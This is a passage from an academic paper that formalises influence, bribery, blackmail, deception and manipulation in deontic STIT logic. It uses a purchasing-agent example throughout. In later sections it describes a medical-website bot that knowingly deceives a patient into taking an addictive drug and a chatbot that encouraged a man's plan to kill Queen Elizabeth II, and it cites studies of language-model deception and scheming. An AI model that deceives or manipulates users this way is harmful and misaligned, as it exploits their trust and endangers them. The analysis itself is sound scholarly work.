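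But this compares policies before any threat is made. Once i has made a threat it is certain to carry out, ordering from B is worth 6 and ordering from A is worth −10. An outcome-based norm can therefore require the company to adopt a policy of refusing and later require j to depart from it. The two obligations do not contradict each other, because they hold at different moments. But i can foresee the later obligation, and if it does, the policy no longer deters i.

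A fixed rule with a penalty can solve this. Suppose the company fines j 3 for ordering from B, even under threat. If j feels a fifth of k's loss, ordering from A is worth 1 to it and ordering from B is now worth 0, so j orders from A. The formula [i infl j]b is then false, and if i knows about the fine, it has no reason to make the threat. If the company instead announces that it will waive the fine under duress, ordering from B is worth 3 again and the threat works. An excuse that people can count on in advance changes their incentives much as a permission does.

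This is a real argument for being strict, but the harm from a mistake falls on k, who had no say in the policy. Strictness also requires larger fines the more a buyer cares about k. A buyer who didn't care about k would need no fine, but if j felt the whole of k's loss as its own, ordering from A would be worth 5 − 20 = −15, and only a fine of more than 18 would stop j from giving in.

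## Bribery and blackmail: offers and threats that turn on a duty

The company's fine discourages j from disloyalty, but a supplier can pay j enough to outweigh it. With a fine of 3, ordering from B is worth 0 to j and ordering from A is worth 5, so j will order from B if B privately pays j more than 5. Such a payment is a bribe, which is a benefit offered to an influencee in return for an act that breaks the influencee's duty to a principal.

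Let o stand for "i has offered j a payment for ordering from B". With the directed marker v_{j,c}, which is true where j wrongs the company c, the definition becomes:

[i dstit]Xo ∧ X□([j dstit]b → v_{j,c})

Agent i deliberately sees to it that j has an offer at the next moment, and at that moment every way for j to order from B wrongs the company. Lorini and Sartor do not define bribes, so this formula extends their work. The formula doesn't require i to keep its word, because no court will enforce a bribe and i may be planning to cheat j as well. It also doesn't require the offer to be large enough to change j's mind.

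### One payment under different duties

Suppose there is no fine and i promises 4 to j, which makes B the rational choice. The payoffs are the same in every row below.

| Whom j buys for | j's duty | What the payment is |
|---|---|---|
| itself, as the owner of a workshop | none | a discount |
| the company, which wants the better quote | to order from A | a bribe |
| the company, which likes both quotes equally and lets buyers keep gifts | none that favors A | an ordinary incentive |
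| the company, which likes both quotes equally and forbids gifts | to take no gifts | a bribe, though j may order from either supplier |

In the last row, j breaks its duty by taking the money. The definition still works there if we replace b with t ("j takes the money") in the second half of the definition.

Agent i could also spend its 4 on the company. Suppose A quotes 100 and B quotes 102.

| What i spends 4 on | Price from A / B | Worth to j of A / B | j's duty | j's rational choice |
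|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100 / 102 | 5 / 3 | A | A |
| a private payment to j | 100 / 102 | 5 / 7 | A | B |
| a price cut | 100 / 98 | 5 / 3 | B | A |

The private payment makes B the better choice for j, although j still ought to order from A. After the price cut, j ought to order from B, but A's lighter paperwork still makes A the better choice for j. So [i infl j]b is false, and an honest supplier can fail to win over a selfish buyer whom a briber would win over easily.

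The result changes if j values following the rule at 3. After the price cut, B is then worth 6 to j and A is worth 5, so j orders from B. The private payment of 4 no longer works, because ordering from A is now worth 8 and ordering from B is worth 7. To corrupt j, i would have to pay more than 5.

### Why both sides break a norm

The definition implies that j breaks a norm by conforming, but not that i breaks one by offering, as the example of the auditor who tests j's honesty showed. The norm on i therefore needs its own justification.

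*Libertarianism and the Paradox of Blackmail* (Dominiak and Wysocki 2026) offers a libertarian explanation of why bribery is wrong. On the libertarian view it discusses, people may pay one another and may urge one another to break contracts, but someone who does both at once becomes an accomplice in the breach. This explains why a successful briber does wrong. It explains less well why i does wrong when j turns the money down, because then there is no breach for i to be an accomplice in.

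Section 1 of the UK's *Bribery Act 2010* makes it an offence to offer, promise or give an advantage to induce or reward the improper performance of a function. Section 2 creates separate offences of requesting, agreeing to receive or accepting such an advantage. The Act's explanatory notes leave the court to decide what counts as an advantage, using common sense.

Conduct is "improper" if it breaches an expectation of good faith or impartiality, or one that arises from a position of trust. The test is what a reasonable person in the United Kingdom would expect. This is wider than a duty fixed by the principal's own rules, so a buyer who takes kickbacks may have acted improperly even if the company tolerates them.

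The law also requires different states of mind for the giver and the taker. The giver must intend to induce or reward improper performance, or know or believe that accepting the advantage would itself be improper. In several section 2 cases, the taker is guilty even without knowing that the performance is improper. A marker for i must therefore depend on what i intends or believes, but a marker for j sometimes need not depend on what j intends or believes.

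Article 15 of the United Nations Convention against Corruption likewise requires states to criminalize both giving bribes to their public officials and taking them, each in its own paragraph. For foreign officials, article 16 requires states to criminalize giving bribes but only to consider criminalizing taking them, so a state can comply while punishing only the giver.

Under Article 15, an "undue advantage" in return for any official act is enough for bribery, even if the act itself breaches no duty. Article 21, on bribery in private companies, requires the act to breach a duty. One way to reconcile them is to say that officials have a standing duty not to sell their decisions, including correct ones, so t, taking the money, is always a violation for an official.

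Lawmakers can also make the verdict on the person who takes a bribe depend on the verdict on the person who offers it. Section 13 of the *Bribery Act 2010* gives a defence to people whose bribery was necessary for the proper work of an intelligence service, and to whoever takes their bribes. In the auditor's test, by contrast, the company's permission covered only the auditor.

Chains of influence also appear in the law. Article 18 of the United Nations convention asks states to consider making "trading in influence" an offence, in which i pays k to abuse k's influence over a public authority j. The influence may be "real or supposed", so i can commit the offence even if k has no influence over anyone, in which case [i infl k][k infl j]p is false.

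### A bot that buys an illegal drug

In 2021 Lorini and Sartor gave the example of a bot that someone pays to buy an illegal drug. Let i be the payer, j the bot, and d "the bot buys the drug". If the payment makes buying the drug j's only rational choice, then [i infl j]d is true, and so is X□([j dstit]d → v_j), because the law forbids every way of buying the drug.

The second formula contains no principal, although this case resembles that of the corrupt purchasing agent. If the bot's owner is happy to have the business, or if i is the owner, the bot betrays nobody. It has done something illegal for money, but that is not a bribe under the definition above.

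In practice, the two cases differ in who can lift the prohibition. The company can approve an order from B, which makes v_{j,c} false, but no owner can release a bot from the drug laws. Both wrongs can occur together. If a pharmacy tells its bot to order only from licensed wholesalers, and a dealer bribes the bot to buy from him, the bot's purchase breaks the law and wrongs the pharmacy. With a separate marker for each norm, the pharmacy can forgive the wrong to itself while the violation of the law stands.

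### Offers that fail and payments that change nothing

A's quote is the better one in each of the following cases, and the verdicts are those of the *Bribery Act 2010*.

| Case | [i infl j]b | [i sinfl j]b | Does i commit an offence? | Does j? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i offers 1, and j refuses | false | false | yes | no |
| j asks for 4, and i refuses | false | false | no | yes |
| j prefers B already, and i pays it 4 | true | false | yes | yes |

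An offer of 1 is too small to change j's choice, but it is still an offence because section 1 covers the offer whatever j does next. The same is true of j's request under section 2.

In the last case, suppose ordering from A is worth 3 to j and ordering from B is worth 5. Agent i has wasted its money and, like the sleeping agent, influences j only in the plain sense. Neither operator matches the law here. A rule against strongly influencing buyers towards a breach would excuse i because i happened to pick an already disloyal buyer, and would excuse the stingy briber because that briber misjudged j's price.

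The law forbids attempts, while the influence operator records only whether i's choice succeeds in making the act rational for j. An operator for attempts would need at least two additions to DR-STIT: G_i for what i aims at and B_i for what i believes. Let o now stand for "i has made j a proposal about p". A possible definition is:

[i att j]p = [i dstit]Xo ∧ G_i X[j dstit]p ∧ B_i ¬[i stit]X¬(rat_j ∧ [j dstit]p)

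Agent i makes a proposal, aims at j's doing p, and believes that its own choice leaves it possible that j will rationally do p. The last condition places the formula for "admitting" an outcome inside i's beliefs. These conditions don't depend on j's actual preferences, so i can attempt to bribe a buyer whom nobody could corrupt. Agent i can also aim at a deliberate act by j, even though no agent can guarantee another's deliberate act.

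Attempting to influence an agent and actually influencing it are independent. The refused bribe is an attempt that doesn't influence j. An agent that buys up A's stock for its own factory influences j without attempting to. An auditor who offers j money only to find out how j responds may also do so, since the auditor isn't trying to get j to order from B.

One could define attempted bribery as an attempt in which i also *believes* the act would break j's duty. Requiring i to *want* the breach would be a mistake, because most corrupt salesmen just want the order and would be glad if the company approved it.

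Even this operator applies too late to cover everything that some laws punish. Article 27 of the United Nations convention allows states to punish attempts to commit its offences. Offering a bribe is already a complete offence, so an attempt at it has to come earlier, for example when i posts an offer that never arrives. Covering that case would require dropping the condition that j has received a proposal.

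### Paying for what is due

A facilitation payment is a small payment to an official for a routine act that the official ought to perform anyway, such as stamping a trader's valid customs papers. Stamping the papers breaks no duty, so the payment meets the definition of a bribe only if the official breaks a duty by taking the money. The *Bribery Act 2010* covers payments of that sort. Its section on foreign officials goes further and doesn't require improper performance. The payer need only intend to influence the official in that role and to gain or keep business or a business advantage. The section makes an exception if the written law that applies to the official permits or requires the official to be influenced in this way, but local custom is not enough.

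It can make sense to forbid i to lead j towards its duty by paying, because the prospect of payment can lead j to neglect that duty until someone pays. Suppose that stamping papers at once is worth 2 to the officer and leaving them for a week is worth 1. The officer stamps them at once. If traders start paying 2 to end a delay, holding the papers until someone pays is worth 3, and delay becomes the rational choice.

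The officer may also demand the money outright and refuse to stamp valid papers without it. The officer then first leads the trader to pay, and the trader's payment leads the officer to stamp. The officer's proposal is a threat when measured against what the trader is entitled to. Even so, section 1 makes no exception for a payer whom the official asked first. A trader who pays, knowing that the officer is not allowed to accept the money, commits the offence unless a defence such as duress applies.

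That is harsh on the honest trader, but an exception for everyone who pays on demand would be too generous, because it would also cover a trader with invalid papers who welcomes the demand. The demand and the payment may be identical in both cases, so a model has to include what each trader was due beforehand to tell them apart.

### Blackmail and the parts of a proposal

A proposal of the form "do this or else" has several parts that can be wrong. Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, separates what the proposer threatens, what it offers in return for compliance, and what it demands. His distinction helps to locate the wrong in each of these proposals to j:

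| Proposal | Act threatened | Act offered | Act demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A salesman: "Order from B and I'll pay you 4" | keeping the money: permitted | paying j: permitted in itself | ordering from B: forbidden |
| A thug: "Pay me or I'll damage your van" | damaging the van: forbidden | leaving it alone: permitted | paying: permitted |
| The company's auditor: "Pay me or I'll report your false invoices" | reporting: permitted | silence: forbidden | paying: permitted |
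| An acquaintance: "Pay me or I'll tell your spouse about your affair" | telling: permitted | silence: permitted | paying: permitted |

The acquaintance's proposal is a standard example of blackmail and a crime, even though no part of it is forbidden. The other three proposals are easier to explain because each includes something that the proposer or j is forbidden to do.

Katz (1993), in *Blackmail and Other Forms of Arm-Twisting*, illustrates the puzzle with a busybody who demands $10,000 to keep quiet about a man's affairs. The busybody could lawfully have told the man's wife. He could also have told the man that he planned to do so, without mentioning money, or asked him for money without mentioning the affairs. Katz gets the same result with a threat to call a strike, so the puzzle doesn't depend on secrets. It doesn't depend on money either, since the busybody could demand sex.

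Berman distinguishes a legal puzzle about blackmail from a moral one. Revealing that someone is gay against their will may be lawful but morally wrong. Threatening to do so unless the person pays is then legally puzzling, but morally it is plain extortion, a threat to do something wrong. Threatening to reveal an affair is both legally and morally puzzling if telling the spouse would have been morally acceptable. A logic that covers both puzzles needs a legal marker and a moral marker for the same choice.

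### Why two permissions don't add up

The logic itself has no difficulty with blackmail. Suppose that i can stay quiet, ask for money, announce that it will tell, or do both of the last two, and that only doing both is a violation. With q for "i asks for money" and r for "i announces that it will tell":

- ◇(¬v_i ∧ q) is true, so i may ask.
- ◇(¬v_i ∧ r) is true, so i may announce.
- ◇(¬v_i ∧ q ∧ r) is false, so i may not do both.

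These are weak permissions in Shi's sense. Dominiak and Wysocki repeat Michael Clark's everyday example that the law lets people be drunk or be in charge of a car, but not both at once. Gordon (1993), in *Truth and Consequences*, adds that the law often forbids people to take money for what they may do for free, such as voting.

A contradiction arises only if the permissions are strong. The formula □(q → ¬v_i) would permit every choice in which i asks for money, even when i also threatens to tell. Walter Block, a libertarian who holds that two lawful acts can never combine into a crime, in effect reads both rights this way and concludes that blackmail should be legal. But hardly any ordinary right is that strong, as the example of the drunk driver shows. This leaves the moral question of why this combination should be forbidden.

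### The leading explanations

James Lindgren answers that the blackmailer bargains with someone else's chips. As Gordon summarizes it, the betrayed wife gets neither the information nor the money. This makes blackmail resemble bribery, in which j sells a decision that belongs to the company. But the busybody is allowed to keep quiet without payment, which leaves the wife just as ignorant. Lindgren therefore has to explain why charging for silence wrongs her when silence alone does not.

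Economists have focused instead on the resources that blackmail wastes. If a blackmailer spends $2,000 on a detective and collects $10,000, the $10,000 only changes hands, but the $2,000 is wasted on uncovering a secret that then stays secret. This is a good reason to discourage people from going into blackmail as a business. Berman objects that it doesn't justify punishing someone who came across the secret by accident and spent nothing.

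Robert Nozick's explanation is that the exchange is unproductive, because the victim would have been better off if the blackmailer had never had anything to do with them. This fits what Gordon calls the central case, in which the blackmailer acquires the secret only to extract money or some other advantage and has no independent wish to publish it. It doesn't fit a gossip who would otherwise have told everyone, because the victim benefits from the gossip's silence.

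Dominiak and Wysocki argue that many blackmailers commit fraud. Once the victim has refused to pay, telling the secret usually gains the blackmailer nothing, so a blackmailer who says "I'll tell" often doesn't intend to and gets the money by lying. They accept that this argument covers only some cases. Like Nozick's account, it doesn't cover blackmailers who really would tell, and most people would not think those blackmailers any better for being sincere.

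Explanations based on motive do better with this case. Berman (2006), in *Meta-Blackmail and the Evidentiary Theory*, distinguishes a type of act from a particular instance of it. Revealing an affair is not always wrong, because people can have good reasons to do it, such as concern for the spouse. But a person who would keep quiet for $10,000 probably has no such reason, so the particular disclosure they threaten would probably be wrong. The threat is then ordinary coercion, a threat to do something wrong. Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, agrees that motive explains why the law punishes the truly puzzling cases, but thinks lawmakers misapply it there.

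*Coercion, Threats, and the Puzzle of Blackmail* (1996) starts from the opposite presumption, that all threats are impermissible unless something justifies them. The puzzle is then why a union may threaten to strike for higher pay. Blackmail is simply a threat that lacks such a justification.

Motive seems to me the most promising of these explanations, but the hardest for a deontic logic to represent. A violation marker can distinguish disclosures by what happened earlier, such as whether i asked for money first, but it can't represent i's reasons. Two people could have the same secret, the same options and the same past conduct, and only one of them would do wrong by telling. To represent this, the marker has to depend on G_i, the operator that attempts also required.

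### Who proposes, and when

One test of the explanations is a variation in which the person who wants the secret kept offers the same sum for the same silence. According to *The Second Paradox of Blackmail* (2015), lawyers commonly treat this deal as lawful, though they call it bribery. On Lindgren's explanation, it would also be wrong, because the spouse still loses out. Explanations based on coercion are compatible with the difference in legal treatment, since the person who takes the money has threatened nobody. STIT logic represents this difference by who moves first. The deal is a bribe in the full sense only if the person who takes the money had a duty to tell, as the company's auditor does.

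An example from Katz shows another way that timing matters. Mildred and Abigail are actresses competing for a part, and Mildred knows about Abigail's affairs. In one version, Mildred threatens to tell Abigail's husband unless Abigail misses the audition. In the other, she posts him a letter that will arrive during the audition, then tells Abigail it is on its way. Abigail stays home to intercept it.

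Mildred influences Abigail to miss the audition in both versions. Only the threat fits the formula for a conditional proposal, because in it Mildred commits to telling if Abigail goes and to keeping quiet if she doesn't. In the other version, Mildred has already posted the letter, so nothing she does later depends on Abigail's choice. Katz asks whether posting the letter should count as blackmail, since in form it is only a warning.

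A norm against conditional threats would not cover the letter. A norm against influence would, but it would have to mention Mildred's aim to avoid prohibiting unintended influence. A supplier that cuts its price and simplifies its paperwork is trying just as deliberately to get j's order, though, so the norm also has to specify which means it prohibits.

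## Influence through beliefs: persuasion, deception and manipulation

A list of forbidden means of influence would normally include lying, but a model that contains only options and payoffs cannot represent it. Suppose A quotes 100 and B quotes 102, and j values following the company's rule at 3. Ordering from A is then worth 8 to j, and ordering from B is worth 3. A salesman for B, i, falsely tells j that A has raised its price to 105. The actual values do not change, but j now thinks the rule favors B. Ordering from A seems to be worth 5 and ordering from B 6, so j orders from B.

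If a modeler using DR-STIT marks choices as rational according to the real payoffs, ordering from A is j's only rational choice, [i infl j]b is false, and j's order from B looks like a slip. The modeler could instead mark ordering from B as rational, but then the model would not distinguish this case from one in which i paid j.

### Adding beliefs to the logic

Lorini and Sartor returned to this problem with Bonnet and Leturc in *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (2021), which gives each agent a set of histories that it cannot rule out, some of which it finds plausible. The agent knows whatever is true on all the histories in the set and believes whatever is true on all the plausible ones, so its beliefs, unlike its knowledge, can be false. Here B_j p means "j believes p", K_i p means "i knows p whatever it chooses", and Kpost_i p means "i knows p, given the choice it is making".

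This logic classes outcomes as good, neutral or bad instead of giving them numerical payoffs. Each agent has one thing it likes and one thing it dislikes. A history is good for the agent if it contains only the thing it likes, bad if it contains only the thing it dislikes, and neutral if it contains both or neither. An optimistic agent judges each choice by its best plausible outcome, a pessimistic agent judges it by its worst, and each picks a choice that no other choice beats. Suppose j thinks that ordering from A could turn out good or bad, and that ordering from B will be neutral. An optimistic j orders from A and a pessimistic j orders from B, so a rumor that A's parts might fail can divert a pessimist but not an optimist.

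The main definitions are:

- Influence: Kpost_i [i dstit]X[j rstit]p. Agent i knowingly and deliberately sees to it that j, if rational, will see to p.
- Persuasion: Kpost_i [i dstit]X B_j p. Agent i knowingly and deliberately sees to it that j will believe p.
- Deception: i persuades j of p, and i believes that p will be false.
- Smooth-talking: i persuades j of p without knowing whether p is true.

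Deception is malevolent if i believes that believing p will be bad for j, and benevolent if i believes that it will be good for j. It is reckless if i knows neither that it will be good nor that it will be bad. Because malevolence depends on belief and recklessness on knowledge, deception is both malevolent and reckless if i expects it to harm j but isn't certain that it will.

According to a theorem by Bonnet and colleagues, i influences j to make a choice if i persuades j that this choice could turn out well and that no other choice will, and i knows that j will be optimistically rational and can make it. This also requires that j would not have made the same choice anyway. If j already regards ordering from A as neutral and from B as bad, it will order from A whatever i says. Persuading j that A is excellent then changes j's beliefs, but i does not deliberately see to anything about the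 order.

The logic also assumes that agents always know which actions are open to them, so i cannot make j believe that j is unable to send A an order when j can. If i falsely tells j that A has sold out, the modeler has to describe this as a lie about what the order would achieve.

### John, the bot and Ann

In the paper's main example, John has back pain, and a bot on a medical website offers him a drug. The bot tells him that the drug will end his pain and is not addictive, although it knows that the drug is addictive.

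| | What John expects after the message | What the bot expects |
|---|---|---|
| John takes the drug | no pain and no addiction: good | addiction: bad |
| John does not take it | pain but no addiction: neutral | pain but no addiction: neutral |

The bot's message changes no physical fact. It works because John already believes that if the bot recommends the drug, the drug will be effective and safe. Once he has read the message, taking the drug is the only choice that he expects to turn out well, so an optimistic John takes it. The bot knows all this, so it influences John to take the drug. It also deceives him malevolently, since it knows that he will become addicted and that addiction is bad for him. (By the general definition, relief from pain together with addiction would be neutral. The example assumes that addiction is bad for John whatever else happens.)

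Bonnet and colleagues also assume that the bot knows John will choose rationally. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because in their logic whatever an agent knows, in the sense of K_i, holds on every history through the moment. John therefore chooses rationally on every history that follows the message. Since his only rational choice is to take the drug, he takes it on all of them, which leaves him with a Hobson's choice. Dropping the assumption solves the problem, because the definition of influence already includes the condition "if rational".

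John's wife, Ann, then learns that the pills are dangerous and removes them from the closet. Doing nothing is now John's only option, so it is trivially rational, and Ann influences him not to take the drug. Bonnet and colleagues call this kind of influence regimentation. Under Lorini and Sartor's earlier operator, it would be only prevention. The 2021 definition is broader because it uses the weaker Chellas operator for John, but it no longer guarantees that he acts deliberately.

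### Failed lies, silence and misleading truths

The 2021 definitions cover only successful deception. If j phones A and learns that the price is still 100, i has not deceived j, though most people would say that i lied. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a study of language models, starts from a psychological definition of deception as a deliberate attempt, "whether successful or not". An operator for attempts, like the one for bribery, would cover the failed lie by treating j's belief that p as i's aim. It would also cover lies that succeed by luck. For example, A's representative could have phoned j with the true price at the same moment but did not, so i's choice did not guarantee j's false belief.

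Deception in this logic depends on what i believes, not on whether p is false. Suppose that A really has raised its price to 105 and i doesn't know it. Then i "deceives" j into a true belief, and j follows the company's rule by ordering from B. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the standard philosophical view that deceiving someone means intentionally causing a false belief. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also requires the belief to be false. On those definitions, i only tried to deceive j.

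Bonnet and colleagues' 2021 definition is surprisingly broad in another respect, since it counts keeping someone in a belief as persuasion. Suppose that A cuts its price, j hasn't heard, and the salesman for B says nothing. If j could learn of the cut only from the salesman, then by staying silent the salesman knowingly sees to it that j keeps believing in the old price, and so deceives j. A norm against all deception would then oblige the salesman to tell j about his competitor's discount, so a sensible norm has to specify who has a duty to inform j.

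Misleading someone with true statements is harder to represent. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) calls this "pragmatic distortion" and separates it from fabrication and omission. For example, i might truthfully tell j that A has warned other customers of higher prices, so that j wrongly concludes that its own quote from A has gone up. Bonnet and colleagues say they don't explicitly model this kind of deception, and treat telling the truth simply as persuasion. Their formula can still apply to j's false conclusion if i knows that j will draw it. But the logic has no operator for what i asserts, so it cannot distinguish a lie from a misleading truth that produces the same belief. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2015) represents communication as well as belief and intention, and defines lies, bullshit, withheld information and half-truths separately.

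Framing is a further difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a "90% survival rate" than one described as having a "10% fatality rate". If the model treats these descriptions as equivalent, believing one is the same as believing the other, so changing the description changes no belief in the logic, even if it changes the patient's choice.

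Beliefs can also change by degrees. In *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025) give each argument in a conversation a strength between 0 and 1, and count a belief as changed when its strength crosses a threshold. Their example comes from a case in which a chatbot encouraged a man's plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot called the plan wise and, when he asked why, replied that he was well trained. In their model, with a threshold of 0.3, the strength of his belief that killing her was his purpose rises from 0.2 to 0.8, drops to 0.4 when he questions the praise, and returns to 0.8 after the reply. A definition limited to a single message and a single belief would leave out much of this process.

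### Deliberate effects and concealment

The deliberative stit also attributes too much to the influencer. Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, imagine a driver who crashes a car on purpose to collect the insurance and kills someone in the process. In the STIT sense, the driver deliberately saw to the death, because the driver's choice guaranteed it and it was not inevitable. Leturc and Bonnet argue that only the crash was deliberate.

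The logic therefore has two operators. E_i p means that i's actions lead to p, side effects included. Ed_i p means that i deliberately brings about p. The model lists each agent's deliberate effects in each world, and Ed_i p is true only if p is on i's list. So "the car crashes" can be on the driver's list when "someone dies" is not, even if the crash guarantees the death. Every deliberate effect must occur, and agents always know what their deliberate effects are. If two things are deliberate effects, so is their conjunction, but a conjunction can be a deliberate effect without each part being one. For example, someone who deliberately eats a hazelnut cake does not deliberately eat the hazelnuts on their own.

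The list is a primitive, like the mark of rationality in DR-STIT. Nothing in the model explains why the list includes the crash but not the death, so a modeler who wants to clear the driver can leave the death off.

Manipulation, on this account, is deliberately using another agent while making sure that it doesn't find out. In a slightly simplified form:

Ed_i(E_j p ∧ ¬K_j Ed_i E_j p)

Here K_j is ordinary knowledge. The formula means that i deliberately gets j to bring about p and keeps j from knowing that i is doing so. In other versions, j acts deliberately, i keeps j from *believing* that i is using j, or i stops j from doing something. An advertiser who openly urges people to buy a product influences them, but one who gets people to buy it by secretly using subliminal images manipulates them. Ann also manipulates John if she hides the pills and makes sure he doesn't find out that she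 is stopping him, but not if she tells him what she has done.

Leturc and Bonnet define persuasion as an agent i deliberately getting another agent j to believe something. They cover two kinds of deception. In a credible lie, i believes that p is false, gets j to believe p, and keeps j from knowing that i believes otherwise. In source concealment, i gets j to believe p and hides that it caused the belief, as people do when they spread rumors to move a stock price. Source concealment doesn't require p to be false, so someone who sends j an accurate anonymous warning about B's parts also deceives j in this sense.

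Their formula for coercion replaces concealment with openness:

Ed_i(Ed_j p ∧ K_j Ed_i Ed_j p)

Leturc and Bonnet describe coercion as influence by pressure without concealment, and their example is a robber with a gun. In their formula, agent i coerces j when i deliberately gets j to do p deliberately and sees to it that j knows this. The formula doesn't include pressure, a threat or a baseline. The table compares it with the account based on threats and baselines, assuming that i succeeds in each case.

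| How i gets j to order from B | Account based on baselines | Leturc and Bonnet's formulas |
|---|---|---|
| openly promises j 4 | offer | coercion |
| openly threatens to damage j's van | threat | coercion |
| threatens j's van anonymously, and hides its role | threat | manipulation |
| secretly buys up A's stock, and hides its role | no proposal at all | manipulation |

The first row is a serious problem. Leturc and Bonnet's own online shopping example has the same result. In one scenario, a customer doesn't trust the seller, knows the seller is trying to make a sale, and buys anyway. Their formula counts this as coercion, although the seller has made no threat. The formula describes open influence, which is worth having an operator for, but to describe coercion it would also need a threat and a baseline.

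Defining manipulation by concealment has a similar weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulative. Leturc and Bonnet's formulas would count successful nagging as coercion. One reply is that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, not the influence. This accounts for a friend who pretends to be hurt to get their way, but not for one who openly nags.

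### What a deceived buyer owes the company

Neither of these logics contains norms, and Cignarale notes that systematic work combining knowledge with obligation is still limited. Adding the violation markers to either logic lets us ask whether i may lie and whether j may act on the lie.

The salesman's false claim about A's price would normally make v_i true. The verdict on j depends on the company's rule. If j must take the quote that is *actually* better, ordering from B breaks the rule. If j must take the quote that seems better after reasonable checks, j may be permitted to order from B. The lie also affects buyers differently according to how much they care about the rule:

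| Buyer | Order after the lie | Does it follow the rule to take the better quote? | Does the buyer think so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| values following the rule at 3 | B | no | yes |
| does not care about the rule | A | yes | no |

The conscientious buyer breaks the rule because it is trying to follow it, while the other buyer follows the rule by accident, since it prefers A's light paperwork. An auditor who looks only at the orders would wrongly discipline the conscientious buyer.

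*A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) separates what an agent ought to do given the facts from what it ought to do given what it knows. It starts from the view that we should excuse an agent who lacks the knowledge needed to meet an obligation, such as a doctor who doesn't know how to stop a patient's bleeding. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds an "ought" based on belief. In its example, a patient who needs urgent surgery ate a full meal an hour before arriving, which makes the anesthetic deadly, but a chart error leads the anesthesiologist to believe that the patient has fasted.

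| | Patient has fasted | Patient has eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Give the anesthetic | 1 | −1 |
| Withhold it | 0 | 0 |

Given the facts, she ought to withhold the anesthetic. Based only on what she knows, she cannot tell the two cases apart and neither action dominates the other, so she has no duty either way. If she is 90 percent sure that the patient has fasted, giving it has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so given her beliefs she ought to give it. If she does and the patient dies, she has met the duty based on her beliefs but failed the one based on the facts. The conscientious buyer is in the same position, except that someone deliberately caused the buyer's mistaken belief.

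### Which kind of ignorance excuses

The simplest knowledge condition for an excuse is v_j ∧ ¬Kpost_j v_j, meaning that j breaks a norm without knowing it. This condition is too broad, because it also excuses a buyer who suspects the truth and goes ahead anyway. An excuse of duress needs other grounds, because a buyer who gives in to a threat usually knows that it is breaking the norm.

*Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo, 2025) builds on the philosopher Rik Peels's example of a father who gives his daughter a piece of chocolate that a maniac has poisoned. The father has no reason to suspect this, so he is blameless. If he had heard on the news that someone was poisoning chocolate in the neighborhood, and had noticed that the bar was open, he would be partly to blame, even though he still didn't know about the poison. On Peels's view, ignorance excuses fully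 only if the agent believes the opposite of the truth or has never considered the matter. Someone who suspends judgment has a partial excuse at most.

Kubyshkina and colleagues express this with an operator I. Ip is true when p is true but p is not true in any other situation the agent considers possible. To cover people who have never thought about p, they let p be neither true nor false in some of those situations. In the purchasing case, I_j v_j means that j is breaking a norm, but is not breaking it in any other situation j considers possible.

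Peels lists four things that an agent can be ignorant of in a way that excuses it, and a dishonest supplier can target each of them:

| What j doesn't know | A lie that would keep j from knowing it |
|---|---|
| that it has the duty | "Your company has dropped that rule." |
| that it can fulfil the duty | "A's ordering system is down." |
| how to fulfil it | "A only takes orders through this form," which really goes to B |
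| what its act will lead to | "Pressing this button just compares prices," when it orders from B |

New information can end the excuse. If a colleague tells j that A's price is still 100, j has to consider that possibility, and ordering from B without checking is then at least partly j's fault. Kubyshkina and colleagues model such news by adding a new situation in which the announcement is true. Standard logics of public announcement instead delete the situations that conflict with it. If j had considered only situations in which the price was 105, this would leave j with none, and j would still count as ignorant.

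The operator does not represent how j came to its belief. I_j v_j holds for a buyer who believes every supplier just as it does for one who has checked carefully. It would be better to place the fault before the order. If j had a duty to phone A before ordering, it broke a norm when it failed to phone, and it can be blamed for that even if it has an excuse for the order itself.

### Lies told for the influencee's benefit

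Suppose that Ann, instead of removing the pills, tells John that the manufacturer has recalled them. He believes her and stops taking them before he becomes addicted. The 2021 definition doesn't count this as benevolent deception, although it seems a clear case. John is still in pain, so the outcome is neutral for him rather than good. Since Ann knows that the outcome will be neither good nor bad, her lie even counts as reckless. To classify it correctly, the definition would need a baseline, as a definition of threats does. It would have to compare the outcome with what would have happened if Ann had said nothing, which is that John would have become addicted.

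Even with that repair, benevolent deception isn't necessarily permissible. A salesman might lie about A's price because he believes j would be happier dealing with B. His deception would be benevolent, but it would lead j to wrong the company, which gains nothing from j's happiness. The definition also requires only that i *believes* the lie will help, so an overconfident liar can meet it.

With violation markers, a norm can permit benevolent deception in some cases and forbid it in others. Ann's lie is easier to defend if John would ignore a warning and there is no time to do anything else. It is harder to defend if she could just as well tell him the truth or remove the pills openly. John's consent could also matter, much as the company's permission does for the auditor. He might ask Ann in advance to keep him off the pills by any means, including lies. But he could not agree to the particular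 lie about the recall, because it would not deceive him if he knew it was a lie.

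## Responsibility for what another agent was led to do

The salesman breaks a norm against lying when he lies about A's price, and the conscientious buyer who believes him breaks the company's rule. The company may want to hold the salesman responsible for both violations, since the buyer would have ordered from A if the salesman had told the truth. But the buyer placed the order and could have placed a different one.

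The salesman didn't guarantee the violation. In the system of violation markers, whether j breaks a norm depends on j's own choice, and j always has some choice that breaks none. So v_j is equivalent to [j dstit]v_j, which makes every violation a deliberate act in the STIT sense, even if j doesn't know that it is breaking a norm. Since no agent can guarantee another's deliberate act, it follows that

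¬[i stit]Xv_j

A common philosophical test of responsibility doesn't cover the influencer either. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) calls an agent counterfactually responsible for an outcome if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome no matter what the others did. Agent j meets this test because it could have ordered from A, but a briber usually doesn't. If i had kept its money, j would have had no reason to order from B but could still have done so by mistake.

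### Causing another agent's violation

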